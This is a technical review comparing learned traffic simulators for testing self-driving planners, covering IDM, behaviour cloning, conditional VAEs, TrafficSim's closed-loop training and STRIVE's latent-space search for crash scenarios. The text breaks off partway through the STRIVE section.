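# Learned traffic simulators for testing self-driving cars: imitation, variational and latent-space models compared

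## Why driving software is tested in simulated traffic

A self-driving car's software works in stages. Perception finds the objects around the car, prediction estimates where they will go, and a planner decides where the car goes next. Engineers test a new planner in simulated traffic to see how it behaves around other road users before it drives on real roads. The car that the planner controls is the ego vehicle. Every other road user in the simulation, including pedestrians, is a simulated driver (called a "sim agent" in papers). A learned traffic simulator is a model trained on recordings of real traffic to move the simulated drivers.

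*Data-driven Traffic Simulation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compares the alternatives to simulated traffic. Road tests are slow and expensive, and immature software puts other people on the road at risk. Test tracks lack the unexpected events of real streets. Volunteers in a driving simulator know that someone is watching them and may drive differently. *SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) adds that two versions of a planner never meet exactly the same situation in road tests, so engineers cannot compare them directly. In simulated traffic, they can restart the same scene as often as they like.

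### The task

The usual definition of the task comes from a public competition that Waymo, the robotaxi company, first held in 2023. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), the model receives a map, the traffic lights and 1.1 seconds of recorded motion, sampled ten times a second. It must then simulate how everyone in the scene, up to 128 road users, moves over the next 8 seconds, or 80 steps. Each simulated continuation is called a rollout. The competition uses only the positions and headings that a perception system would report, so entrants don't have to render camera images.

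Two rules make this a simulation task and not a forecasting one. The model has to work step by step, reading the updated scene before each new step, and it has to keep the ego vehicle separate from everyone else. Writing $o_t$ for the positions at step $t$, the rules amount to

$$p(o_t \mid \text{past}) = \pi(o_t^{\text{ego}} \mid \text{past}) \times q(o_t^{\text{others}} \mid \text{past}),$$

where $\pi$ is the planner and $q$ is the traffic model. Both read the same past and neither needs to know the other's next move. A tester can therefore take out one planner and put in another without touching the traffic.

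### Replayed cars and rule-following cars

Suppose the ego vehicle is stuck behind a slow lorry, and its planner decides to move into the left lane, where another car is coming up from behind. In the recording, the human driver stayed behind the lorry. A real driver in the left lane would see the indicator and slow down, hold speed or close the gap.

Log replay, the simplest way to supply traffic, makes the other road users repeat their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. If the ego vehicle moves into the left lane when it did not do so in the recording, a faster car behind it in that lane will drive into it. Montali and colleagues conclude that replay badly overstates how aggressive real drivers are, because a replayed car never gives way. Replay is perfectly realistic as long as the ego vehicle does what it did in the recording, but becomes less realistic as its simulated behaviour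 diverges from its recorded behaviour. Ransiek, Reis and Sax (2024) call this growing difference simulation drift in *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Agents for Realistic Driving Simulation*.

Even a small drift, such as slight braking, is enough to make the car behind run into the rear bumper. Bergamini and colleagues counted 60 rear collisions when they tested a planner under log replay, and 2 when they tested the same planner with traffic moved by a learned model. Some of the extra collisions were crude signs of a real fault, because the planner had failed to pull away at a green light. Still, *NuPlan* (2021), the first paper on a widely used benchmark for planners, cites earlier work in which non-reactive traffic caused the vast majority of interventions in simulation.

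The usual repair is a formula. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to study jams on German freeways. It sets a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car in front, and the speed $\Delta v$ at which that gap is closing:

$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

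The first two terms in the bracket bring the car towards its desired speed $v_0$. The last term slows the car when the gap falls below a desired gap $s^*$, which is made up of a standstill distance $s_0$, a time headway $T$ of 1.6 seconds, and an allowance for closing speed. The constants $a$ (0.73 m/s²) and $b$ (1.67 m/s²) are the rates of everyday acceleration and comfortable braking.

The formula ignores vehicles in the next lane. Treiber and colleagues present it as a single-lane model and consider only situations in which lane changes do not matter. If it controls a car in the left lane travelling at 20 m/s, with a desired speed of 120 km/h, a standstill distance of 2 m and a leader 60 m ahead at the same speed, the car's desired gap is 34 m and it accelerates gently, at 0.4 m/s². When the ego vehicle indicates and edges towards the line, the acceleration stays at 0.4 m/s² because the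 leader is still 60 m away. Once the ego vehicle crosses into the left lane, 10 m in front and at the same speed, the gap drops from 60 m to 10 m in a single step and the formula returns −7.8 m/s², more than four times comfortable braking.

*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) ignore another car's attempt to change lanes, then brake too hard when it merges anyway. A planner can take advantage of this by pushing in and letting the other cars stop. Hagedorn and colleagues found that IDM traffic inflates most planners' scores.

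Treiber and colleagues built the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) for freeway congestion, where it reproduces the patterns they observed, and it needs no training data. On the nuPlan benchmark, it clearly improved on replaying recorded traffic. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards learning-based planning* that IDM cars, which follow the centre line of their lane, cause fewer false collisions and let scenes run longer. They still replay pedestrians and cyclists, whom they consider too uncooperative to model. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, criticise planner benchmarks for still relying on IDM traffic. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, find that most popular simulators use rules or replay to generate traffic.

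### Learning from recordings, and drifting away from them

The plainest way to learn from recorded drivers is behaviour cloning. It treats driving as supervised learning: collect pairs of a situation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the driver took in it, then fit a model $\pi_\theta$ that minimises the average mismatch,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\, a_i\big).$$

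How well a learned traffic model works depends on whether it runs in open or closed loop. An open-loop test gives the model recorded situations and scores its predictions. In closed loop, the model's own output becomes part of its next input. Montali and colleagues rule out any challenge entry that computes all 8 seconds of traffic at the start and then plays them back, because those simulated cars, like cars replayed from a log, would not respond when the car being tested changes lanes.

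Two papers from Lyft's self-driving division illustrate the difference using the same recordings. In *One Thousand and One Hours*, Houston, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to forecast 5 seconds of a road user's path from the recorded scene. Bergamini and colleagues trained a similar network to move every road user one step at a time, with each step starting from the network's previous output, while the ego vehicle followed its recorded path. The figures are average distances from the recorded positions, in metres.

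| Seconds ahead | Open-loop forecast, Houston and colleagues | Closed-loop rollout, Bergamini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 2.99 |

After 5 seconds, the simulated road users are on average 3 m from where the real ones were, which is most of a lane's width. The comparison is rough, since the two networks predicted different quantities and the experiments weren't designed to be compared. Some of the distance is also not error, because a driver who braked in the recording might just as reasonably have kept going.

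Part of the problem is compounding error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard account, in which a model that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in recorded situations can make as many as $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps of its own driving. For example, if a model errs once in a thousand steps and its mistakes stay isolated, the expected number of mistakes in an 80-step rollout is 0.08. If instead the first mistake puts the car somewhere no recorded driver ever was, and every later action is wrong too, the expected number is 3.2, about forty times as many. Over 160 steps it is 12.2, nearly four times the 80-step figure.

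Real drivers recover from small slips, and Ross and colleagues base their remedy, DAgger, on that. They let the model drive, ask an expert what to do in the situations it gets into, add the answers to the training data and retrain. The number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run, provided an expert who took over after a wrong action could recover with little further error. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions such as this one, no method can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can question the expert at will. Most slips on the road are recoverable, but getting the expert's answers is a practical obstacle. Suo, Regalado and colleagues (2021) note in *TrafficSim* that someone would have to supply the full range of human responses, and the recorded drivers are no longer available to do it.

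Newer theory suggests the problem is worse for steering than for text. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in systems that naturally damp out disturbances. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial. The exponential result applies to models that are smooth and deterministic, or that add only simple noise. In the paper's experiments, committing to several actions at a time and sampling actions from a diffusion model (which turns random noise into an action by stages) both helped. The contrast with discrete actions lends some support to traffic models that pick each movement from a fixed vocabulary of motion tokens, as a language model picks words. I would not rely on it heavily,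 because the proof assumes a learner that does not know how the system responds to its actions, whereas the designer of a traffic simulator writes the rule by which a simulated car moves.

### One past, two futures

Behaviour cloning has a second weakness, which would remain even if errors never accumulated. For example, half the drivers at a junction might go straight on and half turn right, with nothing in the past second to show which a driver will do. Three seconds later, a car that went straight would be 20 m beyond the centre of the junction, at (0, 20), and a car that turned would be 20 m to the right of the centre, at (20, 0).

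A network trained to minimise squared error has to make a single prediction. If it always predicts "straight", it is exactly right half the time and 28 m off the other half, for an average squared error of 400. The midpoint, (10, 10), is 14 m from both outcomes and has an average squared error of 200, so training converges on it. But (10, 10) is the corner between the two roads, so the simulated car drives into the kerb, which no driver in the recordings did.

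What the network lacks is the driver's intention, and a latent variable stands in for it: an unobserved number or vector $z$ that the model samples. Sohn, Yan and Lee (2015), in *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models*, developed the conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) for problems of this kind, where one input has several good outputs. Call the context $x$ (the map and the past second) and the recorded future $y$. The model has three networks:

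- The prior network sees only $x$ and gives a distribution $p(z \mid x)$ over what the driver might intend.
- The encoder also sees the recorded future. Its distribution, $q(z \mid x, y)$, is the posterior.
- The decoder takes $x$ and a sampled $z$ and produces a future.

During training, the encoder looks at what the driver did and codes it into $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the future from that code. In simulation there is no recorded future to look at, so the model draws $z$ from the prior and decodes that. For this to work, the prior has to offer the sort of codes on which the decoder trained, and the training objective sees to it:

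$$\log p(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x,y)}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big).$$

The left side is the probability that the model assigns to what really happened, which we want to maximise. The first term on the right is larger when the reconstruction is more faithful. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they coincide. Sohn and colleagues derive the inequality from an exact equation with one more KL divergence on the right, between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior. Nobody can compute that term, but it is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound. Traffic models usually turn the bound into a loss to minimise, reconstruction error plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, where the designer chooses the weight $\beta$.

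In the junction example, let $z$ be either 0 or 1, each with prior probability one half. The encoder assigns $z = 1$ to cars that turn and $z = 0$ to cars that go straight, and the decoder learns to map $z = 1$ to the endpoint (20, 0) and $z = 0$ to (0, 20). The reconstruction error falls from 200 to 0. The KL divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, because the posterior is certain while the prior is evenly split. With $\beta = 1$, this penalty is much smaller than the reduction in reconstruction error. In simulation, the model draws 0 or 1 with equal probability, so every simulated car either turns or goes straight.

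A badly chosen weight $\beta$ can spoil this. With $\beta = 500$, the same coding adds 347 to the loss, while the average path, which hits the kerb, adds only 200. The model therefore minimises the loss by ignoring the latent and predicting the average again. With $\beta$ near zero, the encoder can use codes that the prior rarely produces, so the decoder reconstructs recorded futures very well but does poorly on codes sampled from the prior.

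A traffic model must coordinate its road users so that, for example, two cars at a crossing don't both decide to go first. Many models do this with a graph neural network. Each road user is a node with a vector that describes its motion and surroundings. For every connected pair, a small network computes a message from the two vectors. Each node adds up the messages it receives, and another small network uses the sum to update the node's vector. After one or more rounds, the model predicts each road user's movement from its updated vector. The same small networks serve every pair, so the model works with three cars or sixty, listed in any order. In the lane-change example, a message from the ego vehicle reaches the car in the left lane directly, a connection that IDM lacks. Suo and colleagues connect every road user to every other and use graph neural networks for the prior, the encoder and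 the decoder.

### Basic measures and the main recordings

Collision rate is the share of simulated drivers that hit something. Off-road rate is the share that leave the drivable area. Displacement error is the average distance in metres between simulated and recorded positions, and its "min" version uses only the best of several rollouts. Diversity is how much rollouts from the same starting scene differ.

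A simulator can score well on collisions or diversity without being useful. Parked cars never collide, as Montali and colleagues observe, and random swerving is diverse. Displacement error does not reliably distinguish driving at the kerb from driving on the road. At the junction, a model that always heads for the corner has the same average error, 14 m, as one that always goes straight. Scoring only the best of several rollouts helps, because a model that samples both manoeuvres will usually produce the right one at least once. Waymo's competition goes further by combining several comparisons with recorded behaviour into a realism score between 0 and 1.

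Most of the data comes from four sets of recordings: the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, described in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021); Lyft Level 5 (Houston and colleagues); nuPlan (Karnchanachari and colleagues); and *nuScenes* (2019), the oldest and smallest.

| Dataset | Hours | Contents | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Motion | 574 | about 103,000 scenes of 20 s | six US cities, 1,750 km of road |
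| Lyft Level 5 | 1,118 | 170,000 scenes of 25 s | one 6.8-mile route in Palo Alto |
| nuPlan | 1,282 | driving sorted into 73 scenario types | Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore |
| nuScenes | 5.5 | 1,000 scenes of 20 s | Boston, Singapore |

The number of hours in a driving dataset is a poor guide to its variety. Lyft's twenty cars recorded almost twice as much driving as Waymo released, but on about 10 km of road. For Waymo's dataset, Ettinger and colleagues searched a far larger archive for merges, unprotected turns and other encounters in which road users affect each other. The nuScenes dataset also consists of hand-picked scenes, but they are labelled only twice a second. Lyft recorded between 8 am and 4 pm, and nuPlan leaves out night and heavy rain, so a simulator trained on either has no examples of how people drive in the dark.

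## Sampling one plan for the whole scene: TrafficSim

Suppose two cars reach a crossing at the same moment, one from the west and one from the south. In recordings of such meetings, the western car goes first half the time and the southern car goes first the other half. A traffic model that samples each driver's move separately can match exactly how often each driver goes, but in a quarter of its rollouts both cars go and crash, and in another quarter both wait.

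One remedy is to move every driver a short step, update the scene and sample again, so that each driver can respond to what the others have just done. Casas, Gulino and colleagues (2020) argue in *Implicit Latent Variable Model for Scene-Consistent Motion Forecasting* that this is slow, because each step has to wait for the one before, and prone to compounding error. They instead sample one outcome for the whole scene.

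### All the randomness in the latents

Their model, built at Uber's self-driving division, forecasts 5 seconds of traffic from laser scans and a map. Call the features of all $N$ road users $X$ and their future paths $Y$. The model draws one latent vector $z_n$ for each road user, and a decoder $f$ turns features and latents into paths:

$$Z = (z_1, \dots, z_N) \sim p(Z \mid X), \qquad Y = f(X, Z).$$

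The decoder adds no noise of its own, so the same latents always give the same paths. The model is "implicit" because it can only produce samples and has no formula for the probability of a given set of paths.

Each $z_n$ consists of 64 numbers drawn from a Gaussian, and a graph neural network sets the Gaussian's mean and spread. Because the network passes messages between every pair of road users, each driver's distribution depends on everyone's situation. The draws are still independent, so coordination comes from the decoder, a second graph network that takes all the latents as input before it outputs any path. At the crossing, it could learn a rule as simple as "the car with the larger $z$ goes first". Exactly one car would then always go first, and each would do so half the time.

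To test how much depends on the noiseless decoder, Casas and colleagues replaced it with one that outputs a separate Gaussian for every position on every path, and sampled the positions from those. The share of forecast paths that collided with another path in the same sample rose from 0.70% to 8.46%, probably because such a decoder can model differences between drivers as noise, which it then adds to each car independently of the others. Removing the message passing raised the collision rate much less, to 1.52% when only the decoder handled each road user separately and to 1.74% when the prior and encoder did so too.

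The nine other forecasters in the paper all scored 2.67% or higher on the same data. The samples also look coordinated. In one scene, a southbound car waits whenever the westbound car goes straight, and pulls out whenever the westbound car turns right.

The weight $\beta$ on the KL term controls how much information the latents can carry. The errors in this table are distances from the recorded positions after 5 seconds. The "best" column uses the single sample with the lowest error over all the cars together, so it does not combine the best path for each car from different samples.

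| $\beta$ | Colliding paths | Error, best of 15 samples | Error, average sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.41% | 1.70 m | 2.58 m |
| 0.05 | 0.70% | 1.53 m | 2.27 m |
| 1 | 0.64% | 1.87 m | 1.95 m |

With $\beta = 1$, the best sample is hardly better than the average one because the model makes nearly the same forecast every time. Its collision score is still good, as it would be for parked cars, and is slightly better than that of the model with $\beta = 0.05$, which Casas and colleagues preferred.

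### From a forecast to a simulator

TrafficSim, which Suo, Casas and Urtasun developed with Sebastian Regalado after working on the 2020 model, puts the same kind of network in a closed loop. It starts from a map, the recorded traffic lights and 3 seconds of past positions, and repeats the following steps every half second:

1. For each road user, the model cuts a patch out of the map, reaching 70 m ahead, 10 m behind and 20 m to either side, and turns it to match the road user's heading. A convolutional network has already processed the whole map, once, so this step is cheap.
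2. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one entry at a time, compresses the road user's recent motion. Map patch and motion together make a vector of 192 numbers.
3. The prior, a graph network, turns these vectors into a Gaussian for each road user's latent, and the model draws from it.
4. The decoder, another graph network, turns features and latents into a plan for everyone: ten positions each, covering the next 5 seconds.
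5. Every road user drives the first half second of the plan. The model throws the rest away and starts again from the new positions.

A third graph network, the encoder, supplies the posterior during training.

Because step 3 repeats, an intention lasts only half a second unless the car's motion reveals it. A driver who drew "turn right" and has begun to brake will probably draw something similar next time, because the prior depends on recent motion, but a driver still far from the junction can switch back and forth between intentions. Likewise, nothing except the last 3 seconds of motion keeps a cautious driver cautious throughout the rollout. Lu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Closed-Loop Probabilistic Multi-Agent Simulator*, instead draw each driver's style once, at the start.

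### The loss and its five circles

At each simulated step $t$, Suo and colleagues combine imitation with a penalty for collisions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \lambda(t)\big[\mathcal{L}^t_{\text{recon}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}^t_{\text{KL}}\big] + \big(1-\lambda(t)\big)\,\mathcal{L}^t_{\text{collision}}.$$

The square brackets contain the usual CVAE loss. Its reconstruction term is a Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The weight $\lambda(t)$ falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 8 seconds, the period covered by the recorded futures in the training data. From then until the rollout ends at 12 seconds, only the collision penalty applies.

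Imitation alone teaches little about crashes, because the recordings contain hardly any. But a plain count of collisions is useless for training, since moving a car by a centimetre usually leaves the count unchanged and so gives the optimiser no direction. Suo and colleagues cover each vehicle with five circles along its length and, for each pair of vehicles, take the two circles whose centres are closest. If $d$ is the distance between the centres and $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the radii, the penalty is

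$$\ell_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{d}{r_i + r_j} & \text{if } d \le r_i + r_j,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If two cars 2 m wide, represented by circles of radius 1 m, are side by side with their centre lines 1.5 m apart, they overlap by half a metre and the penalty is $1 - 1.5/2 = 0.25$. Moving them 10 cm further apart lowers it to 0.20, which gives the optimiser a direction for reducing the overlap. At 2 m the cars just touch and the penalty reaches zero, so near misses are not penalised.

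The model adds up this penalty over the steps of the plan and caps it at 1 for each pair. An overlap of half a metre that lasted six steps would come to 1.5 and count as 1. (The published formula has "max" where the cap requires "min". As printed, it would charge at least 1 for every pair, including cars on opposite sides of the scene.)

### Training on the model's own driving

Unlike behaviour cloning, TrafficSim trains on its own rollouts, which creates a problem when a rollout differs from the recording but is still good driving. If the recorded driver went straight and the rollout turns right, comparing the two penalises the turn and pushes the model back towards the average of the two paths, which runs into the kerb.

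Suo and colleagues therefore draw the rollout's latents from the posterior for the first 8 seconds. The encoder takes the recorded future as input, so the rollout roughly follows the recording, and most of the remaining distance between the two is error worth correcting. After 8 seconds there is no recorded future to encode, so the latents come from the prior. The collision penalty applies throughout to plans sampled from the prior, because the simulator uses such plans after training.

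Training on posterior samples can teach the decoder to rely on information that is unavailable in simulation. If the car ahead brakes at second 3 of the recording, the encoder can store that fact in the following driver's latent, and the decoder can learn to brake in response to the latent instead of the car ahead. In simulation, the latent is drawn from the prior, which has no access to the recorded future. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2023) identifies this problem in models that infer a driver's type from the recorded future, and finds that it greatly reduces performance. TrafficSim's KL term limits how much information the latent can carry, and drawing a new latent every half second limits how long a bad one can affect the simulation, but Suo and colleagues ran no experiment that isolates the effect.

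TrafficSim also backpropagates through the simulated steps during training. This is possible because each new position is computed from a decoded plan, and the next features from that position, using only differentiable operations. The random draw is differentiable too if it is written as $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the random part and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the network's outputs. Training can therefore trace a collision at second 6 back to a decision at second 2.

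Suppose the model steers a car 10 cm too far left in every half-second step. Behaviour cloning puts the car back on its recorded path before each prediction, so ten steps produce ten errors of 0.1 m and a total squared error of 0.10. In a rollout the car is 0.1 m off after one step, 0.2 m after two and a full metre after ten, for a total of 3.85, almost forty times as much. Training on the rollout also penalises the first steering decision for its effect on all ten positions. DAgger would need an expert to label the drifted positions, but here the recorded path serves as the correction.

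This works because the simulated world consists only of boxes on a map. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey from Nvidia, describes closed-loop training as much harder for systems that drive from sensor data, because every simulated step must then be rendered, which takes a lot of computation.

Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026) argue in *Rectify, Don't Regret* that gradients should not flow through the steps, and they name TrafficSim among the methods that allow this. They worry that the model can reduce its later errors by changing an earlier prediction so that the car ends up somewhere easy to predict from, and never learn to recover. They trained models that replanned every 1.5, 2 or 3 seconds. When gradients flowed between steps, each model collided least at the interval used in its training. Models trained with the gradient cut generalized better to faster replanning.

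Those experiments moved a single car through replayed traffic, so they don't settle whether the criticism applies to a simulator. TrafficSim's own figures are consistent with the criticism but don't confirm it. Its collision rate is 0.50% at the training rate of two updates a second, 0.85% at one update a second, and 0.96% at one every two seconds. But drivers who update less often also have less chance to react, which would raise collisions anyway. Only a run with more than two updates a second could show which explanation is right, and Suo and colleagues do not report one.

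### Results on Uber's recordings

The data were 6,500 snippets of 25 seconds each, about 45 hours in total, from several North American cities. Suo and colleagues sampled 15 rollouts from each starting scene, each lasting 12 seconds at 2 Hz. They compared TrafficSim with IDM, the 2020 model and four other learned models. MTP forecasts each road user independently, while ESP moves road users step by step in response to their neighbours. The third adds artificial swerves to the training data so that the model learns to recover, and the fourth learns from a second network trained to tell simulated driving from real.

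| Model | Collisions | Rule violations | Error, best of 15 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 1.19% | 0.25% | 3.03 m | 4.01 m |
| MTP | 11.00% | 9.67% | 1.47 m | 7.15 m |
| ESP | 4.08% | 4.79% | 1.56 m | 0.29 m |
| 2020 latent model | 2.90% | 4.37% | 1.33 m | 1.17 m |
| Artificial swerves | 3.78% | 8.23% | 1.22 m | 2.29 m |
| Adversarial imitation | 10.05% | 8.34% | 1.19 m | 4.89 m |
| TrafficSim | 0.50% | 2.77% | 0.57 m | 2.50 m |

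The error is averaged over the first 8 seconds, again with one rollout chosen for the whole scene. TrafficSim's error is less than half that of any other model. IDM rarely crashes, but it does not drive like the people in the recordings. Suo and colleagues trace some of its collisions to junctions where the state of the traffic lights is only partly known, because IDM, unlike a learned model, cannot infer from the movement of other cars which of them have a green light.

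A collision counts only when the area two boxes share exceeds a tenth of the area they cover together. Suo and colleagues chose this threshold because the labelled boxes are slightly larger than the vehicles, so even recorded traffic sometimes appears to collide. Two cars 4.5 m long, nose to tail in one lane, have to overlap by about 80 cm to count as colliding, so gentle rear-end bumps are not counted for any model in the table.

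Rule violations are leaving the drivable area or running a red light. Human drivers commit them at a rate of 1.26% in the recorded data. TrafficSim's rate is 2.77%, more than twice as high. It is also eleven times IDM's rate of 0.25%, although the paper calls the two similar. IDM's rate is unrealistic too, because its cars are tied to the centre line and have little opportunity to break a rule.

The diversity column is the least reliable. It gives the average distance between the two most different rollouts, after a filter has removed paths that break traffic rules. The filter does not remove collisions, and MTP, which has the most collisions, gets the highest score. IDM scores well because Suo and colleagues gave its cars random desired speeds between 10 and 20 m/s, which spreads them out along the lane without adding new manoeuvres. They acknowledge that unrealistic variety can inflate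 the measure. In the preprint's abstract, they claim that the traffic is more "realistic and diverse", but in the conference version they claim only that it is more realistic.

### Which part did the work

Suo and colleagues also trained four reduced versions. "Unrolled" means trained on the model's own rollouts, with backpropagation through the steps.

| Plan length | Unrolled in training | Collision penalty | Collisions | Rule violations |
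|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | no | no | 5.92% | 10.19% |
| 10 steps | no | no | 2.32% | 3.43% |
| 1 step | yes | no | 1.28% | 3.30% |
| 10 steps | yes | no | 0.60% | 3.02% |
| 10 steps | yes | yes | 0.50% | 2.77% |

Unrolling reduced collisions the most, by 78% for the model that plans a single step (from 5.92% to 1.28%) and by 74% for the model that plans ten. Planning ten steps instead of one cut collisions by 61% without unrolling and 53% with it, even though the cars drive only the first step of each plan. Presumably a model that must predict the next 5 seconds has to account for which cars will cross paths. The collision penalty lowered the collision rate by only another tenth of a percentage point. The table has no error bars, and a second training run might not reproduce a gain this small.

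All five versions sample the whole scene jointly, so this experiment cannot show what joint sampling contributed. The closest comparison is with the adversarial imitation model, which used TrafficSim's feature extractors and graph network and was also trained through the simulated steps. It sampled each car's next position from a separate Gaussian, and it collided twenty times as often as TrafficSim. But it also had a different training signal, which Suo and colleagues describe as hard to train with, so separate sampling does not explain the whole gap. The decoder experiment by Casas and colleagues is still better evidence for joint latents, although it tested 5-second forecasts, not a simulator.

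Nobody outside Uber could check these numbers because the recordings are private, and rivals who wanted a comparison had to rebuild TrafficSim on public data. The tests also did not cover the simulator's main purpose, which is to test a separate planner. The model moved all the traffic itself, and no outside planner took part except in an experiment that used the model's rollouts to train one. In a real test, another program would drive the ego vehicle, but TrafficSim's joint sample includes a plan for that vehicle too.

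*MixSim* (Suo, Wong and colleagues, 2023), published two years later with the same first author, describes latent spaces of this kind as hard to interpret and manipulate, because a tester who wants a particular car to take the exit can't know which numbers in $z$ to change. MixSim instead gives each simulated driver an explicit route along the road network and an independent policy for following it. It keeps the training on unrolled steps, and the paper measures the benefit on Argoverse 2, a public dataset, using two baselines without routes that differed only in their training. The baseline trained with behaviour cloning had a collision rate of 1.51% and an off-road rate of 4.22%, while the one trained with unrolling had rates of 1.21% and 1.81%. The rates for recorded traffic were 0.80% and 1.58%. Unrolling therefore also helps on public data and without joint latents, though it reduces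 collisions much less than on Uber's recordings. The rollouts were also half as long, and only some of the vehicles were simulated drivers. The paper also tests MixSim with an aggressive outside planner on simulated highways, where 1.42% of MixSim's simulated drivers collided.

### Repairing a plan before anyone drives it

TrafficSim plans 5 seconds ahead but executes only the first half second, so it can check a plan and change it before the cars move. Suo and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, both of which look for collisions in the first 2.5 seconds of the plan.

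Rejection sampling throws away a plan in which cars collide and draws new latents, up to ten times. If every attempt fails, it keeps the plan with the lowest collision penalty. Rejection sampling reduced the collision rate from 0.50% to 0.33%.

Latent optimisation keeps the draw and adjusts it. With the network's weights fixed, it takes five small steps down the slope of the collision penalty,

$$Z \leftarrow Z - 0.01\,\nabla_Z\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}},$$

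and decodes the result. Collisions fell to 0.12%. One could instead push the overlapping cars apart directly, but that might produce a sideways hop that no driver could perform. A changed latent still passes through the decoder, which has learned from recorded driving and replans the other cars to match. Distances from the recorded paths did not change with either method. Rule violations rose slightly, from 2.77% to about 3%, perhaps because some cars now avoid a crash by leaving their lane.

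Like TrafficSim, *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) samples all road users jointly, but it uses a diffusion model instead of a variational one. It steers the latents during simulation with penalties based on the map and on collisions, and uses the same controls to make the test harder, though somewhat less realistic.

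## Searching the latent space for crashes: STRIVE

TrafficSim's latent optimisation moves latents away from collisions, but they can also be moved towards collisions to produce crashes deliberately. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021), which appeared at a conference in 2022, introduced STRIVE, a method that does this. Given a recorded scene and a planner, STRIVE changes how the other cars drive until one of them hits the ego vehicle.

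Ordinary sampling finds such scenes slowly. The rule-based planner in the paper crashed in 1.2% of unaltered recordings, and a model that imitates the recordings well should not produce crashes much more often. Directly editing another car's path finds crashes sooner, but many of the edited paths are unrealistic, such as a swerve across a junction into the ego vehicle that is physically possible but that hardly any driver would make. In a latent space, points near those encoded from the training data decode into driving that resembles the recordings, and the prior measures how typical each point is.

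### A traffic model built for searching

STRIVE's traffic model, like TrafficSim's, is a CVAE built from graph networks. Each car's latent has 32 numbers. Unlike in TrafficSim, one latent covers a car's whole 6-second future, so a search over ten cars adjusts only 320 numbers.

The decoder is autoregressive, meaning it feeds its output at each step into the next. At each half-second step, the network passes one round of messages between the cars and outputs a forward and a turning acceleration for each car. A bicycle model then computes the new positions. It treats each car as a rigid frame with one front and one rear wheel, so the car cannot move directly sideways.

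The bicycle model slightly reduces accuracy. Its displacement error, measured on the best of ten samples, was 1.74 m, compared with 1.72 m for a version that outputs positions directly. It also left the drivable area in 10.6% of its forecasts, compared with 7.2%. Rempe and colleagues kept the bicycle model so that cars would still move realistically when a search pushes latents to values that were rare in training.

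### The search

The first 2 seconds of each scene stay as recorded, and the search changes only the next 6:

1. The encoder converts the recorded future into latents, and a short optimisation adjusts them until the decoded scene closely matches the recording.
2. The decoder turns the current latents into paths. The planner receives the other cars' paths and drives the ego vehicle among them.
3. The search adjusts a latent that stands for the planner, so that the decoder imitates what the planner just did.
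4. It moves the other cars' latents towards a collision.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat 200 times, which takes 6 to 7 minutes for a scene with ten cars.

Step 3 is there because the planner is a black box. The search can run it but cannot compute gradients through it, and without gradients it does not know which way to move a latent. STRIVE therefore gives the ego vehicle its own latent, $z^{\text{plan}}$, and fits the decoded path $\hat Y^{\text{plan}}$ to the planner's real path $Y^{\text{plan}}$:

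$$\min_{z^{\text{plan}}} \; \big\|\hat Y^{\text{plan}} - Y^{\text{plan}}\big\|^2 - \alpha \log p(z^{\text{plan}} \mid x).$$

The second term, with a very small weight $\alpha$, keeps the latent likely given the context $x$ (the map and the past). The decoder can then supply gradients in the planner's place. By the end of the search, the imitation was on average 1.23 m from the rule-based planner's real position, less than a third of a car's length. Rempe and colleagues also tried estimating gradients by running the planner repeatedly with slightly different inputs, but this was about 40 times slower.

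Step 4 minimises a sum of four terms:

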